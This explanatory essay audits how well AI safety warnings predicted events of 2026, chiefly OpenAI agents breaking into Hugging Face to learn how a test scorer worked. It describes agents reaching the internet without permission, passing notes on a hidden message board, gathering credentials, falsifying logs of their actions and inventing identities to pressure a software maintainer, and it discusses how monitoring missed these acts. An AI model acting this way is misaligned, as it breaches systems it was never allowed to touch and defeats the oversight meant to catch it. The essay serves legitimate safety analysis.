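A warning stays unscored if the developer acted on it and nobody can show what would have happened otherwise. It counts as a false alarm if the condition it specified was met and the failure did not follow, or if thorough tests show that the unmodified system would have been safe. A precaution that could not have prevented the failure is not a reason to leave the warning unscored.

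Suppose that, of the 8 warnings developers acted on, 3 meet the test for prevented hits, 1 is a false alarm and 4 stay unscored. The body has 7 hits among 16 scored warnings, so its precision is 44%. The auditor should also report that precision would be 35% if all 4 unscored warnings were wrong and 55% if all were right.

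## What does the dated record of AI warnings show so far?

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good case to audit closely because several groups had warned of something similar, and the companies and outside investigators have since published an account of it with dates. The rest of the record is thinner, and much of it is forecasts of how capable AI would become, not warnings of harm.

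### Who knew what in the Hugging Face case

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's blog post of 26 August and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, released the same day. The "message board" was a place on an internal server where agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart left notes for one another.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent tries to reach the internet and fails | No sign that staff noticed |
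| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents | No sign that staff noticed |
| 19 May | METR publishes its Frontier Risk Report | The public |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team, which also sees message board activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
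| 5 July | After an outage, another alert leads responders to a serious compromise of an internal service | Security responders, whose leaders do not grasp the role of the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an autonomous agent | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
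| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs | The public, including what staff saw in May and June |

Accounts of the OpenAI accidental attack start on different dates. OpenAI's blog timeline starts on 12 May, and its technical report goes back to 8 May. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August, starts with the launch of a training run on 7 May.

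There is a larger discrepancy over when the attack on Hugging Face began. The day after that talk, the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that the agents had been planning the hack in early May. OpenAI's later reports do not support this. Some agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI found no evidence linking their activity on 26 May to the later intrusion. The outside investigators traced the attack to projects that agents began after 8 July. A warning issued on 1 June would therefore have come more than five weeks before the break-in itself, as well as before its disclosure.

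The public also learned of the intrusion before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, three days before that discovery, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected. A scorer who assumed that a developer always knows first would get this case wrong.

Nobody outside OpenAI has checked what its staff knew in May and June. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the outside report, focused on 7 to 13 July. It did not cover the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's own investigation. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI.

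METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The three also disclose that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in affected some judgment calls in the drafting. They stand by their conclusions, but the dates that matter most for judging the company's response still depend on the company's own account.

### Was METR's report a timely hit?

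METR studied the most capable internal models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between February and March. Its Frontier Risk Report, as summarized in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

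The July incident matches the first conclusion only loosely, because OpenAI had started the agents itself, although they did not have permission for what they did next. The incident fits another of METR's findings much better, that agents given hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish them or to appear to have finished them. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had solved. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to get clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

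However, this pattern was already evident on 19 May. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests, and companies shared 2 anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports a developer publishes about a new model. METR has kept updating the list, so some cases may be newer than the report. But the report also drew on system cards, so a careful reader of those cards could have seen the pattern without METR.

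The lead time therefore depends on which claim a scorer takes from the report:

| What METR is taken to have warned of | Who could see it, and when | Lead time from 19 May |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break rules to finish hard tasks | Readers of system cards, before 19 May | Negative |
| OpenAI's agents go online without permission | An OpenAI team, about 26 May | About 7 days |
| Agents seriously compromise an OpenAI service | Security responders, 5 July | 47 days |
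| Agents break into another company | The public, 16 July | 58 days |

The last row looks the most impressive but deserves the least credit, because METR's summary does not mention attacks on other companies. Such an attack had also already happened, since the earliest of the three break-ins by Anthropic's Claude was in April. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic discovered the break-ins after the Hugging Face disclosure by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, six of which were involved in them.

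That is about one run in 23,500, and Anthropic found them only because it searched for them. The public had no way of knowing in May, but a competent observer with Anthropic's logs could have known. By that stricter standard, METR was late on break-ins as well.

METR's strongest evidence of foresight is its forecast that the problem would grow. None of the 44 catalogued incidents involved an agent taking effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs. In July, Wijk and colleagues found agents researching how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it small-scale. This is a step in the direction METR had predicted less than two months earlier.

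A strict scorer would still give limited credit for it. METR's summary gives no probability or deadline for rogue deployments becoming "more plausible", and almost nothing could have shown the forecast to be false. The claim about hiding from investigators is easier to test and was fairly accurate. OpenAI uncovered the activity within about a day of starting to investigate the 19 July alert. But its investigations of 27 June and 5 July had not ended the problem, and the model behind most of the July activity was newer than those METR had studied.

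The fairest score is that METR's warning about overreach came late, while its warning about the growth of overreach was timely but imprecise. The break-in at Hugging Face should not count as a separate hit. Cotra, who works at METR, says in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that "even I was surprised by how obsessively" the agents thought about the scorer. METR should not judge any of this, since it issued the warning and helped investigate the incident.

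### What else were OpenAI's staff seeing?

OpenAI's staff saw evidence of a problem in May and June, but it counts as a warning here only if somebody wrote down what the problem might lead to and told a person who could act. Scorers can use the evidence mainly to date when insiders could see that agents were escaping their limits, which was about 26 May.

Critics have treated these signals as proof of negligence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed several of them and failed to act on others. OpenAI partly agrees. It wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in its technical report that they "could have".

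Everyone who wrote those sentences already knew the outcome. All 16 entries in OpenAI's blog timeline are about the incident. The timeline leaves out the other alerts that staff handled in the same weeks and that came to nothing, the equivalent of what Wohlstetter called noise in the Pearl Harbor case.

Responders probably saw plenty of other suspicious activity around the time of the 27 June alert. The alert came from a test designed to make agents hack software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so suspicious network traffic was less remarkable there than in an ordinary office. Cheating was also common. METR had judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating. Letting the test continue was an understandable mistake if responders saw fifty similar alerts a month, but a serious lapse if this was the only one that year. A fair reviewer would ask OpenAI how many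 similar alerts there were before deciding.

Besides the noise, there was a second problem: OpenAI had detected what was happening twice, but the knowledge did not reach the people who needed it. The responders on 27 June correctly worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. Eight days later, the leaders handling the July outage did not understand that the message board existed or why it mattered. Another team had seen signs of it about 40 days before the outage. Concluding that the knowledge was not passed on does not depend on hindsight, because it compares what two groups inside the company knew at the same time.

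OpenAI thought it had solved the problem after the outage, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI has automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they were not running on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim rests on a retrospective test of a single case, and OpenAI gives no false alarm rate. For a related review, OpenAI says it had used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. The result is encouraging, but the monitors' performance on the next incident will be a better test.

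### Did the Institute know it would happen?

The Institute for Security and Technology titled its August article *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, a stronger claim than any METR made. The Institute's February framework contained no probabilities or dates, and isolated incidents in 2025 had arguably already reached the level the Institute assigned to the events of summer 2026. The remaining support for the title is the further incidents the article cites and the Institute's 2025 exercises.

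The incident it considers most worrying came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. During cybersecurity tests in which agents were allowed to use the internet, the institute recorded 17 actions it had not sanctioned, 15 by an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. The institute found no evidence of harm but called the incident the first clear case of autonomy and deception in a real setting without specific prompting.

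These events resemble the behaviours in the February framework, but the level the Institute for Security and Technology assigns them is open to dispute. Under its scheme, incidents reach Level 2 when they move from a test environment into real use and several signs point to the same behaviour. The agents were all being tested when they reached real systems. The Institute acknowledges this but counts the incidents as real use, and another reader could reasonably put them at Level 1. A rule written in February for tests that affect outside systems would have settled which level applies.

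The exercises, which dealt with an emergency at an AI company, are more promising evidence of foresight. The Institute says they showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do, which describes OpenAI's handling of the June alert quite well. If the Institute wrote this down in 2025, it identified the weakness at least a year before the breach. But the August article summarizes the exercises after the fact, and an auditor should score only what the Institute published or recorded at the time. The finding also describes conditions in 2025, so it counts as a forecast only if the Institute said what would follow.

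The Institute's most useful contribution may be its observation that all the incidents shared three conditions: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. A future warning could give the probability of an incident under these conditions. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 offer a starting point for that estimate, although the rate among runs that met all three conditions must be higher.

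### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

METR was involved in another dispute about timing in 2026, this time over a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. AI systems now do part of the work of developing their successors, and Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that meeting this threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the speed-up must plausibly be due to AI.

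In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote there that it "seems plausible" that the company did exceed a factor of two overall. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

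METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. It suggested that calling the factor "roughly two" would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

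Anthropic's sentence was technically true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the measurement was far too imprecise to distinguish the two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in a separate assessment of progress at Anthropic in October, estimated that capabilities were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. An honest summary of such evidence would say that the company may or may not have crossed the threshold. The private version came close to this, but the public version left it out.

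On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. If METR's suspicion about the July models is right, the acknowledgement came almost four months late, but Anthropic's reasoning implies that it was not late. The policy allows both readings because a company can "expect" something long before observing it, and outsiders cannot tell when the expectation began.

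Outsiders also cannot check METR's side of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to state whether its findings depended on redacted material, and listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The assessment also says that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

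The public therefore knows exactly when METR reached its conclusion but has little way to judge whether it was sound. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, had not seen the unredacted report either, and relied on the public text when she wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. METR could help by publishing a hash of the full text now and the text itself once the secrets lose their value.

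The episode counts against the view that safety researchers always exaggerate. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz adds that the findings did not surprise him. That may be true, but it is a recollection, and a scorer would want a number he published before November.

### What the wider scorecards measure

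Several people have tried to score larger sets of AI predictions. Their results are hard to compare because the attempts differ in what counts as a success and who judges it.

An online tracker rates the predictions in AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario about how AI might speed up its own development. In April 2026, it rated 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. That count combines events that had happened with events that only seemed likely to, and a prediction for 2027 that is "on track" can still fail. Because the predictions all belong to one scenario, a single change in the pace of AI could also change many of the ratings at once. By November, Mowshowitz judged that the acceleration METR found was several months ahead of the scenario.

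The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, publishes predictions for the coming year and later grades them itself. Its record is 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% if partial hits count as failures, 57% if each counts as half a hit and 67% if they count as successes. Choosing a rule after seeing the results could therefore add up to 19 percentage points to the score. But because the report publishes its misses, it is more trustworthy than a body that mentions only its successes.

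AI Digest ran a survey of AI forecasts and Epoch AI analysed the answers, so the forecasters did not grade their own predictions. Outside grading removes one source of bias, because forecasters can't count their own near misses as correct. It doesn't make the questions harder or more important.

The broadest review is Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which covers 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

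Todd was also one of the forecasters under review, and he does not seem to have graded himself leniently on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. He had predicted that the best model would score 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Todd expected faster progress than most people did, so his 62-point error is good evidence of how far expectations lagged.

These scorecards mainly cover what AI can do and how fast the industry grows. Accuracy on these questions is relevant to warnings of harm, because someone who expects capable agents in 2026 has reason to worry about them earlier than someone who expects them in 2036. But a forecaster could have predicted every benchmark score of 2026 correctly and still have been wrong about whether agents would break into other companies, how much damage they would do, or whether developers would stop them. METR, conversely,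 underestimated the acceleration at Anthropic but was broadly right about how agents behave under pressure.

None of the four has a list of warnings of harm that includes the ones that did not come true. A scorer can calculate the hit rate of the State of AI Report, but not what share of the AI safety field's warnings came true.

### Right early, or crying wolf?

People who defend the safety field's record can point to a consistent pattern of warnings that came true. Researchers predicted in 2016 that reward hacking would grow as systems became more capable, and it did. METR warned in May 2026 that agents under pressure would overstep their limits and that the danger was rising. Within two months, agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, to improve their test scores, an incident that OpenAI itself now calls a "warning shot". In the weeks that followed, Anthropic and Meta both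 said their own models had hacked real systems during testing. When forecasts of the pace of AI progress were wrong, they usually predicted too little.

Sceptics can also point to warnings that have looked excessive in retrospect. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing concerns about malicious use. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics have cited the episode as a false alarm ever since.

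Sceptics can add that the incidents of 2026 did limited harm. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and the British tests caused no known damage. METR wrote in its progress report that it knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios taking egregious action to gain long-term power. Many predictions of catastrophe rest on that behaviour. The sceptics argue that a cheating scandal should not count as a hit for researchers who warned of a catastrophe.

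GPT-2 is a weaker example than it seems. OpenAI gave no probability or deadline, and it released smaller versions first as a precaution, so part of the warning is void under the rules for warnings that somebody acted on. Releasing the full model tested the rest, and the result counts against any claim that GPT-2 itself was dangerous. It is much weaker evidence about the more capable models that came later.

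The objection about scale is stronger. A warning that agents will cheat should be scored separately from a warning that AI will escape human control, and being right about the first should not automatically count as being right about the second. The two sides disagree about how closely the two problems are linked. Defenders see the July agents as an early stage of the larger problem. They can cite OpenAI's finding that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Sceptics can answer that the group's purpose was still to pass a test, and that some agents declined to take part. They can also cite OpenAI's finding that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for customers.

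Neither reading follows from the incident alone. Evidence that agents seek access even when no task rewards it would favour the defenders. The sceptics would have the better argument if better monitoring and tests without impossible tasks made such behaviour rare in more capable models. Cotra told Axios that relying on secure test environments is a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable within six months.

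Both sides also choose their examples by outcome. Defenders start from events that happened and look for people who predicted them, while sceptics start from warnings that came to nothing. Neither method can show how often warnings prove correct. AI safety researchers also differ from one another as forecasters. Greenblatt underestimated the acceleration at Anthropic, for example, while Mowshowitz says he himself did not. Their average record would be little help to a government deciding which of them to consult.

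The dated evidence shows that safety researchers have been right about several kinds of misbehaviour, but they often gave their warnings after the first examples were public. Many of them underestimated the speed of progress rather than exaggerating it. Their warnings of catastrophe remain untested, even after the break-ins of 2026.

Some newer claims will be easier to check. In November 2026, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. The claim has a date and a condition, but it still needs a probability, a test for whether the acceleration compounded, and a definition of superintelligence that both sides accept before November 2027.
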